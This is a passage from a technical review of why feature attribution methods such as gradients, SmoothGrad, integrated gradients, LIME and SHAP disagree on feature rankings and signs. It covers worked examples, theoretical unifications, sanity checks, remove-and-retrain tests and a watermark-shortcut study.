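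Its results still suggest that the ten methods' rankings of image patches differ by more than small random errors. If random errors were the only difference, averaging the methods should cancel out some of them. But on a test that masks the top patches, where a lower score is better, a simple average scored 0.37 on ImageNet and the best single method scored 0.34. On images of skin lesions, the average scored 0.57 and the best method 0.52. However, a few poor methods could also have made the average worse.

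*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* has supplementary tables with separate scores for 11 methods, including vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and IG but not LIME or SHAP. One of the tests, insertion, reveals an image's pixels in order of their rank and measures how quickly the class score recovers. The result depends only on the order of the pixels, so two methods with clearly different insertion scores must have ranked the pixels differently.

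For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, the mean insertion score was 0.19 for the vanilla gradient, 0.32 for IG and 0.56 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad only averages vanilla gradients, but with the benchmark's noise level and 25 noisy copies of each image, it ranked features in a substantially different order. Methods with similar formulas therefore don't always produce similar rankings.

The same tables suggest that the similarity between two methods can depend on the network. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the vanilla gradient that discards negative values when the backward pass goes through a ReLU. On ResNet-50, which contains ReLUs, guided backpropagation had an insertion score of 0.37, compared with 0.19 for the vanilla gradient. On a vision transformer, which normally uses a different function instead of ReLU, both methods scored 0.257 for insertion and 0.163 for deletion, a similar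 test that removes pixels. Going by their formulas, the two methods should produce identical maps on a network without ReLUs, although equal averages don't prove that they did.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLIFT to explain a network that detects brief disruptions of sleep in time series, and compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP. Both methods use the network's internals, so the comparison can't show whether such methods agree with LIME or KernelSHAP.

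### Signs

None of these studies reports sign agreement between gradient methods and LIME or SHAP. Simons reports Kendall's tau, as do Neely and colleagues. Aswani and Shetty use four of the measures from Krishna and colleagues, but neither of the two that involve signs. Xu and colleagues average the absolute scores of the pixels in each patch, which removes the signs before the comparison.

Kamp and colleagues use the sign indirectly, because they define the top k as the tokens with the highest scores, not the largest absolute scores. This excludes a token that counts strongly against the predicted label. If another method gives that token a high positive score, agreement@k records only that one method selected it and the other didn't.

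Sign conflicts may also have lowered some of the tau values. If tokens are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, a token that scores +5 under one method and −5 under another can fall from first place to last, whereas a ranking by absolute size ignores the change of sign. Neely and colleagues describe a ranking by importance score, which could mean either. Their tau of 0.11 for DistilBERT might therefore reflect disagreement about direction as well as size.

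According to Aswani and Shetty, Roy and colleagues (2022) measured sign, feature and rank agreement between LIME and SHAP on tabular data, using models that predict software defects. The comparison didn't include the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad or IG.

Users may not notice a sign conflict either. The display that Kraft and colleagues built for sleep specialists shows only positive scores above a threshold. If a second method gave one of the highlighted signals a negative score, the display would leave it blank, and the specialist couldn't tell whether the signal was evidence against a disruption or didn't matter.

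### Which findings hold across studies

| Finding | Does it hold across studies? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods often rank features differently | Yes | The finding holds for text classification and news summaries, with several measures. |
| Closely related formulas agree best | Mostly | IG with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP are the top two pairs on all five tasks from Neely and colleagues. LIME and KernelSHAP hardly agree in the thesis by Simons, perhaps because of too few samples. |
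| Agreement is lower for more complex models | Yes, in few comparisons | Mean tau is 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Krishna and colleagues also found less agreement for more complex models. |
| Agreement is lower for more complicated inputs | Partly | It is lower for pairs of texts with the BiLSTM but not with DistilBERT. It is lower for longer news articles, but the models also differ. |
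| LIME stands apart from the other methods | No | It does for news summaries. For Kamp and colleagues, LIME and Partition SHAP agree most. |
| Gradient methods agree more among themselves than LIME and SHAP do | No | Krishna and colleagues found this, and Kamp and colleagues found the reverse. |

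## Why do the rankings and signs differ?

Attribution methods can disagree even when the model is linear. Take f = 3x₁ − x₂ + b, where b is any constant, with the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −4 and a baseline of zeros:

| Methods | Score | x₁ = 0.5 | x₂ = −4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | weight | 3 | −1 | 1-2 |
| Gradient × input, IG, SHAP, LIME with on/off switches | weight × (value − baseline) | 1.5 | 4 | 2-1 |

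The order reverses and x₂ changes sign. SmoothGrad averages derivatives that are the same everywhere, and C-LIME fits a linear model to outputs that are already linear, so both recover the weights. The other methods measure how much the output changes when a feature moves from its baseline to its actual value. That change is the weight times the distance, regardless of the other features' values. The constant b does not affect any of the scores.

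In a linear model, the two groups of methods give a feature opposite signs exactly when its value is below the baseline. Both signs are correct, as with debt in the loan refusal. If a table's columns have an average of 0 and the baseline is also 0, about half of the values get opposite signs.

The weight of x₁ is three times that of x₂, so the order reverses when x₂ is more than three times as far from its baseline as x₁. If the two distances are independent and follow the same normal distribution, this happens for about 20% of inputs. With weights of 1.5 and 1, it would happen for 37%.

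The LIME library can produce a different list because, with binning turned off, its coefficients are slopes per standard deviation. If x₁ had a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ of 5, the scores would be 3 and −5, which have the gradient's signs and SHAP's order.

### The same two groups in real tables

Han and colleagues found these groups in two real datasets. In one, the task is to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features. In the other, the task is to predict whether an applicant for home-equity credit will fall seriously behind on payments, using 24 features of the application. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained 100 test predictions.

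Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad gave scores similar to each other. A second group also gave similar scores: LIME, KernelSHAP, IG, gradient × input and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline and records how far the output falls. For the linear regression, the first group recovered the model's weights and the second recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

The neural networks showed the same grouping, but they may have been close to linear. On life expectancy, their test error was only about 16% lower than the linear regression's. On credit, they were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for the logistic regression. The experiment is good evidence for the effect of multiplying by the input, but it provides little evidence about strongly nonlinear models.

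Han and colleagues also compared raw scores, using the sum of absolute differences and the angle between two lists. Scores in different units can have a large sum of differences even if they rank the features identically, so the distances don't show how often the order changed. Signs probably changed less than they would in many other datasets, because the researchers scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. This means no feature can be below a baseline of 0, so a linear model would give the same signs under both groups of methods.

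### Each method as a linear approximation

Han and colleagues explain the disagreements by treating eight methods as linear approximations of the model. Each method alters the input x₀ by some random amount ξ, then looks for the linear function g that best matches the model f over these altered inputs:

g* = the linear g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ

The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly g matches f. The coefficients of g* are the attribution. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their gradients, using the squared distance between them. With a baseline of zeros, the methods correspond to these choices:

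| Method | How it alters the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| IG | Multiplies the input by a random fraction from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the input by a random fraction that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
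| LIME | Switches features off, with more weight on copies close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with SHAP's weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Squared error, applied to the change in output |

In the worked example, the sign of x₁'s effect depends on the neighbourhood over which it is measured. The function's x₁ term is 6x₁ − x₁², and the input is x₁ = 4. The vanilla gradient is the slope of the tangent there, −2. IG's average slope between 0 and 4 is +2, the slope of the straight line joining the curve at those two points. The tangent is more accurate near the input. At x₁ = 4.1 it is off by only 0.01, compared with 0.41 for IG's line. At x₁ = 0, IG's line is exact and the tangent is off by 16.

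The proof of Theorem 1 in the paper, which covers the gradient methods, uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The gradient of a linear function is its coefficients, so the coefficients that best match the gradients at many noisy copies of the input are the average of those gradients. That average is SmoothGrad, and it becomes the vanilla gradient as the noise shrinks. For IG, the fraction multiplies the input, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and the best coefficients are the average gradient times the input.

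All features must share the same random fraction, because IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. If each feature had its own fraction, the altered inputs could fall anywhere in the box between the two. The scores in the worked example would then be 8, 3 and 3.5 instead of 8, 4 and 3.5, and x₂ and x₃ would swap ranks.

Theorem 2 covers the methods that switch features on or off. LIME and KernelSHAP already fit weighted linear regressions, so the proof only has to show that sampling combinations uniformly and weighting them is equivalent, on average, to sampling them in proportion to their weights. For occlusion, each coefficient has to match only one change in output, so the best coefficient equals that change.

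The two groups disagree about a linear model because their g's use different units. The neighbourhood doesn't matter there, since one linear function fits the model perfectly everywhere. SmoothGrad's g takes the feature as its input, so its coefficient is a slope per unit of the feature. KernelSHAP's g takes the switch as its input, so its coefficient is the change in output when the switch goes from 0 to 1, which moves the feature from its baseline to its value. Han and colleagues show that rewriting the loss in terms of the feature makes the methods in KernelSHAP's group recover the weights of a linear model. For IG, this amounts to leaving out the multiplication by the input.

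Some attribution methods, such as DeepLIFT and absolute gradients, don't fit this scheme. DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, but an approximation of a function can depend only on the function itself. Absolute gradients are never negative, so they can't match a negative weight.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate in every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. Any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d somewhere in another neighbourhood.

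In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the line segment from the original input to the input where the explanation is most wrong. If x₁ runs from 0 to 6, for example, every straight line differs from the curve 6x₁ − x₁² by at least 4.5 somewhere. The tangent at 4 is off by 16 at x₁ = 0, and the line from IG is off by 12 at x₁ = 6.

Some explanations are still better than others, because once someone has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, some linear function fits best. The bad neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about, since the point with the largest error may be an applicant who couldn't exist. The theorem also doesn't predict that two methods will rank features differently, since two linear functions with different slopes can still put the features in the same order. For a linear model, d is 0 and the theorem has no consequences, but the rankings can still conflict because of the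 features' units.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects which methods do best in tests. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. Methods did best when the test's alterations resembled their own. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added.

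### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree

C-LIME never computes a derivative, yet its expected scores match SmoothGrad's. With one feature, the proof of this result from Agarwal and colleagues takes three steps. The slope of a least-squares line through the noisy copies a is

slope = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

The copies follow a normal distribution with mean x and density p, and the derivative of that density is

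p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a) / σ²

Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da

The last integral is the average derivative over the noisy copies. Dividing by σ² leaves that average, which is SmoothGrad's expected score. The same argument works for each feature when there are several features and the noise is independent across them.

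Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts in its proof fails if the function jumps. Suppose a decision tree adds 10 points once income passes $35,000, and an applicant earns $30,000. With σ = $5,000, SmoothGrad gives income a score of 0, because the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. C-LIME gives it about 0.48 points per thousand dollars, because perturbed copies of the applicant with higher incomes tend to have higher outputs. Neural networks built from ReLUs have no jumps, so the theorem applies to them.

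In tests on small networks for three datasets, the two methods' scores nearly matched with about 100 or more noisy copies. The scores converged more slowly for a network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%. These tests measured the distance between the methods' scores, and even a small difference can swap the order of two features whose scores are close.

### When gradient-based methods coincide

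Ancona and colleagues looked for the conditions under which gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP give the same scores. ε-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. Like DeepLIFT, it amounts to a backward pass that uses a different slope at each non-linear unit. If the unit turns z into h(z), and z̄ is the value of z at the baseline, the slopes are:

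- gradient × input: h′(z)
- ε-LRP: h(z) / z
- DeepLIFT: [h(z) − h(z̄)] / (z − z̄)

For a ReLU with input z, the derivative used by gradient × input and the output-to-input ratio used by ε-LRP are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when it is negative. The two methods therefore give identical attributions in a network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by comparing how the methods divide the effects of interacting features.

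DeepLIFT and IG also match them if the baseline is zero and the network has no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. For DeepLIFT, every z̄ is then 0, so the third slope reduces to the second. For IG, doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input, and averaging it changes nothing.

Most networks do have biases, and even one bias can make the methods give different results. The one-feature network from the sensitivity example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a bias inside the ReLU. At x = 2, gradient × input gives 0, while IG and DeepLIFT both give 1. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) overstates the equivalence when it describes DeepLIFT's standard rule as equivalent to gradient × input without mentioning these conditions.

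DeepLIFT often approximates IG well, particularly for simple models. Ancona and colleagues found that the two diverge when a network multiplies units together, as the gates of an LSTM do. Transformers also multiply units when they apply attention, which could contribute to the low agreement between IG and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT. But the two methods agreed much better on the BiLSTM that Neely and colleagues tested, which also has gates, so multiplication can't be the whole explanation.

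A stricter requirement in the same paper is that, for any group of features, the scores add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. Gradient × input, IG, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion meet it for every group only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores. A very shallow network trained on IMDb reviews came close to this case because each word contributed almost independently of its context, and the five methods were practically equivalent.

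### What a curved function adds

Multiplying the vanilla gradient by the input puts it in the same units as IG, so any remaining disagreement comes from the shape of the function. In the worked example, gradient × input gives x₁ a score of −8, while IG gives it +8.

Saturation is the simplest cause. Gradient × input misses a rise that has already levelled off, while IG and SHAP include it. The curve for x₁ turns downwards after x₁ = 3, so the sign also changes.

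Interactions cause disagreement among methods that all measure contributions from a baseline. The term x₂²x₃ adds 6 points in the example. The share for x₂ depends on how steeply the term rises as x₂ goes from 0 to 1, and therefore on the value of x₃ in the meantime:

| Method | Value of x₃ while x₂ changes | Points for x₂ | Points for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
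| Shapley values | 0 in half of the orders, 6 in the other half | 3 | 3 |
| IG | rises from 0 to 6 in step with x₂ | 4 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 6 |

IG gives more to x₂ because the term contains its square. For a product x₂ᵃx₃ᵇ and a baseline of zeros, IG divides the points in the ratio a to b, while Shapley values always divide them equally. The two methods would agree completely if the term were x₂x₃.

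*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that applies to the other three rows. If the methods represent a feature's absence in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction effects. The paper uses the example model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The effect of x₁ alone is zero when averaged over x₂, but it is 3x₁x₂ when x₂ is known. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, both ways of scoring x₁ give 3x₁, so the disagreement disappears.

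Their model also shows that methods can disagree even when features don't interact. The feature x₃ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₄ varies around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. For an input where both equal 1, x₃ scores 1 and x₄ scores 2 if SHAP fills in missing features from background rows. If SHAP instead uses the expected output given the known features, each feature also gets credit for what it reveals about the other. The scores become 1.62 for x₃ and 1.38 for x₄, so x₃ now ranks higher.

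Rapidly changing gradients mainly affect images. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11 as x changes by a few thousandths. The vanilla gradient could give x almost any rank and either sign, depending on the exact input, whereas SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives it a steady score of 1.

A deep image network may have fluctuations like this for thousands of pixels. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all four gradient-based methods they tested, including IG, were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. Averaging along a line therefore doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

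### Settings that reorder the features

One method can also disagree with itself if the settings change. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see. The worked example is sensitive to two of them, the baseline and the noise level:

| Method and setting | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 6 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline of 0 for x₁ | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1-2-3 |
| IG, baseline of 3 for x₁ | −1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2-3-1 |
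| SHAP, baseline of 0 for x₁ | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 1-3-2 |
| SHAP, baseline of 3 for x₁ | −1 | 3 | 4.5 | 3-2-1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | −2 | 12 | 1.5 | 2-1-3 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | −2 | 12 | 2.25 | 2-3-1 |

When the baseline of x₁ changes from 0 to 3, x₁ drops from first place to last under both IG and SHAP, and its score becomes negative because the curve peaks at 3 and falls by one point from 3 to 4. With this baseline, IG gives the same order and signs as SmoothGrad with σ = 1, although with a baseline of 0 the two methods rank every feature differently.

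SmoothGrad gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₃ a score of 1.25 + σ², so x₃ overtakes x₁ once σ exceeds 0.87. That threshold is about 17% of the difference between the largest and smallest values in the input. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of this difference, so two users who follow their advice could get different rankings.

More noise (a larger σ) makes explanations steadier, but the scores then describe the model's behaviour over a wider area. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the expected scores of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where G is the size of the model's largest gradient.

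*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) reviews earlier work on baselines for images and climate data. In 2020, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee argued that a baseline should represent missing information, and that a black image often doesn't. In 2023, Mamalakis and colleagues compared several baselines for IG and SHAP in climate modelling and concluded that each one can be used to answer a different scientific question.

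Schlegel and Hänsch then measured what happens when only the replacement for missing pixels changes. Their network marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one square patch at a time and scored it by how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the flooded area. They tried five replacements:

- the lowest value in the image
- the average value of the background
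- a random constant based on the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order

When the lowest value replaced a patch, nearly every patch got a positive score, and dry land generally scored higher than water. Water looks dark in radar images, so this replacement makes dry land resemble water. The average background value, the random constant and the patch from another image gave results similar to one another, probably because most of these replacements looked like dry land.

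The clearest conflict occurred in a group of images with wide rivers. Water had positive scores and dry land had negative ones with the average background value, but the signs reversed with shuffled pixels. The model, images and scoring formula were the same in both cases.

Schlegel and Hänsch formed their groups of images partly from the scores under the average background value. The consistent signs within a group under that replacement are therefore partly a result of the grouping, but the reversal under shuffling is not. They compared the score maps by eye and with histograms and report no rank correlations, so the size of the effect on rankings is unknown.

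Larger patches also got larger scores, and the score of a narrow river depended on how much land was in the same patch. Similarly, when Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

### Explaining a score or a probability

A classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability. With a single logit, the conversion multiplies every entry of the vanilla gradient by the same positive number, so the order and signs stay the same. The ranking from IG can change. If the output of the worked example is a logit, explaining the probability instead gives these scores:

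| Method | Logit | Order | Probability | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 8, 4, 3.5 | 1-2-3 | 0.466, 0.002, 0.032 | 1-3-2 |
| Shapley values | 8, 3, 4.5 | 1-3-2 | 0.28, 0.03, 0.19 | 1-3-2 |

The probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.99 only a fifth of the way along IG's line. Almost all the change happens in that first stretch, where x₂ has hardly any effect because its contribution depends on x₂²x₃. IG therefore moves x₂ to last place, and the two methods agree on the order for the probability even though they disagree for the logit.

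With several classes, the vanilla gradient can also give different rankings and signs for a class's score and its probability, because the probability depends on the other classes' scores too. Suppose classes A and B are equally likely. Raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to A's score and 3 to B's, while raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to A's score and subtracts 1 from B's. The gradient of A's score is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first with a positive sign. The gradient of A's probability is (−0.25, 0.5), so x₁ ranks second, and its sign is negative because raising x₁ increases B's score more than A's.

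## Does disagreement show that a method is wrong?

Some researchers have treated low agreement as evidence against an attribution method. In the best-known case, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients.

### Attention weights and the case for agreement

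Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with absolute gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Attention and gradients had a mean Kendall's tau between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a much simpler network that averages its word representations, tau was between 0.48 and 0.84.

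Unimportant words can lower tau, but Jain and Wallace had a good answer to this objection. Such words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on nearly every dataset those two agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

Attention is therefore the outlier among the three measures, but that doesn't necessarily make it wrong. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds when a word changes, so we would expect them to agree. An attention weight measures how much the network draws on one position in the text, and in a BiLSTM that position already holds information from other words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't "ground truth" and that how strong the correlation must be is subjective.

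*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) also makes an argument that doesn't depend on agreement between methods, which is that very different attention weights can leave the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the output was 0.01 with both. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) points out that this experiment detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the trained network might never produce the alternative weights. But that paper's adversarial training also produced alternative weights, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes this as a sign that attention isn't always faithful.

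### Several rankings can be faithful

Other researchers later reported higher agreement as an improvement. One group, for example, changed a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with IG. Neely and colleagues reject this reasoning. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does with an input, so several different rankings can be equally faithful. If one sentence says that a man is asleep and another says that he is running, the contradiction depends on both "asleep" and "running", so either word could reasonably be ranked first.

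They argue that without a known correct ranking, correlation shows only how similar two rankings are. If agreement were a test of correctness, their results would mean that at most one of the five methods came close to the ideal.

If there is a single correct ranking, disagreement proves that at least one ranking is wrong. Two rankings with a tau of 0.11, the mean for DistilBERT, put about 45% of token pairs in opposite orders. Only one of the two can order each of those pairs correctly, so at least one method gets 22% or more of all pairs wrong. The calculation doesn't show which method that is. If several rankings are correct, disagreement doesn't show that either method made an error.

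### When a conflict does reveal an error

Whether there is a single correct ranking depends on the question. In the loan example, the vanilla gradient's −4 for debt and SHAP's +60 are correct answers to different questions.

When two methods are meant to compute the same quantity, disagreement does show that at least one is wrong. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP run on all feature combinations are both supposed to give Shapley values, so they should agree for the same output and baseline. DeepSHAP is wrong for one of the two equivalent networks that DeepLIFT scores differently.

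A user can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct attribution. For example, a loan officer would be wrong to read SHAP's +60 as advice to take on more debt, because that would lower the applicant's score. The gradient and SHAP conflict here only because the officer has used both to answer the same question.

Agreement doesn't rule out errors either. SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected scores, so using one to check the other adds little. Methods from different families can also share a mistake. In a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues, cited by Neely and colleagues, LIME and SHAP both tended to give the top rank to a token that contributed nothing. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls agreement a circular test because methods score well by agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right.

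### Replacing what the model has learned

One test that doesn't compare methods is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this in two ways with image classifiers:

- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new attribution with the original.
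- They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the real labels.

An attribution that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned. Vanilla gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

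When Adebayo and colleagues ranked features by absolute IG or gradient × input scores, the correlation with the original ranking stayed high even after they had randomized many layers, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

The multiplication by the input explains the difference. Here are invented gradient × input scores for three pixels:

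| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Score, trained | Gradient, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −3 | −2.7 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The ranks are the same for both networks because the bright pixel dominates and the black pixel always scores 0. Only the signs show that the network has changed. Two methods that multiply by the input can therefore agree on ranks largely because both multiply by the same pixel values.

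Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method is faithful. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 quality measures and included three fake methods: random scores, an edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image. The random scores did well on the randomization measures because they change every time. Low correlation after randomization shows only that the map changed, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes from it that its highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

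Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used images that combined several objects, and networks trained to label only one of them. On these tasks, vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so both methods passed. The paper found no reason in these tests to prefer one over the other.

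### Removing features and retraining

Another kind of test removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much worse the model does. If the model isn't retrained, the result depends heavily on what replaces those features. Stassin and colleagues found that changing the replacement pixels from black to white or random values could change the ranking of the methods. For one network, two such measures ranked the random scores well. No measure of faithfulness consistently ranked all three fake methods badly.

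In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It replaces the top-ranked features in both the training and test data, then trains a new model. Because the new model has trained on altered inputs, a drop in accuracy suggests that the missing features carried useful information. According to Neely and colleagues, gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings in this test.

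However, the new model can use features that the original one ignored. If income and job title carry the same information, removing income may not reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied completely on income. ROAR therefore measures how much information the dataset loses, which is only indirect evidence about the original model.

Katakam recently applied ROAR to two tabular datasets: Adult, which records whether people have a high income, and Credit, which records whether credit-card clients default. Katakam compared SHAP, IG, LIME and gradient × input with a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input. For each method, Katakam averaged the absolute scores over the training data to get one overall ranking, then replaced the highest-ranked features with their means, from the top 5% up to the top 50%, and retrained a neural network each time.

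The published result is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, where lower is better. Dividing it by 0.5, the width of the range, gives the average accuracy:

| Method | Adult: area | Adult: average accuracy | Credit: area | Credit: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.3940 | 78.8% | 0.3813 | 76.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.3942 | 78.8% | 0.3834 | 76.7% |
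| LIME | 0.3951 | 79.0% | 0.3743 | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 79.5% | 0.3755 | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 80.1% | 0.3787 | 75.7% |

The areas differ by at most 0.0065 on Adult and 0.0091 on Credit. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But the benchmark has no random ranking as a control, so the results can't show that any of the methods beats chance.

Another reason the differences are small is that removing features reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy with all the features was 81.5% on Adult and 77.4% on Credit. Removing features by IG's ranking lowered average accuracy on Adult by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for AGOP-IxG's. With four of the methods, accuracy on Adult rose slightly after the first removals. On Credit, about 78% of clients didn't default, so always predicting "no default" would be at least as accurate as the network.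 A test based on accuracy can therefore do little to distinguish the methods on Credit.

The ranking in this test is also an average over thousands of people, so two methods could produce the same overall ranking and still disagree about most individuals.

Katakam's tests on artificial data found larger differences between the methods. Each dataset had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label, and a known formula gave the correct scores for each prediction. These are the mean Spearman correlations with the correct ranking:

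| Method | Linear formula | Curved formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

LIME did best of the four established methods on the linear formula and worst on the other two, so no single ranking of methods holds for all kinds of data.

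However, the correct scores describe the formula behind the labels, not the network. On the two harder datasets, the network fitted every training label, including the random errors, but got only about 85% of test labels right. It may have responded to features that the formula ignores, and a faithful method would then lose points for attributing its output to them. For those two datasets, the correct scores are also the formula's gradient × input, which may favour a method built on gradient × input. Katakam designed both the winning method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

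### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A common use of attributions is to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the images:

- In the first, 80% of dogs but only 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue.
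- In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was no clue at all.
- In the third, no image had a watermark.

The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a clue. Their chance of scoring a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph fell from 92% to 79% when watermarks were equally common in test photographs of both animals.

The attributions barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues used IG, GradientSHAP, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. All five methods gave pixels in the watermark area roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had been trained on useful or useless watermarks explained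 only 2% to 3%.

All five methods would therefore have scored the watermark as important, whether or not the network had learned to treat it as a sign of a dog. Clark and colleagues attribute this to visual salience, meaning that the methods give high scores to bright or sharply outlined parts of an image.

With the colour code reversed, so that bright pixels had low numbers, GradientSHAP and one form of relevance propagation gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. IG did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. A method that multiplies by the distance from a baseline of zero can easily behave this way, because reversing the code changes which pixels are close to zero.

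The study is strong evidence against using the size of these scores to detect a shortcut, but it doesn't show that training has no effect on them. The watermark scored higher in networks trained without watermarks than in the others, and across all three versions the training data explained 8% to 31% of the variation. Clark and colleagues didn't test vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, and they took absolute values, which removes the signs that were most sensitive to the weights in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

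### What IG and SHAP can't establish

Suppose the loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that anyone who uses IG or SHAP to answer this may do no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and is linear. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get in a model with no other features.

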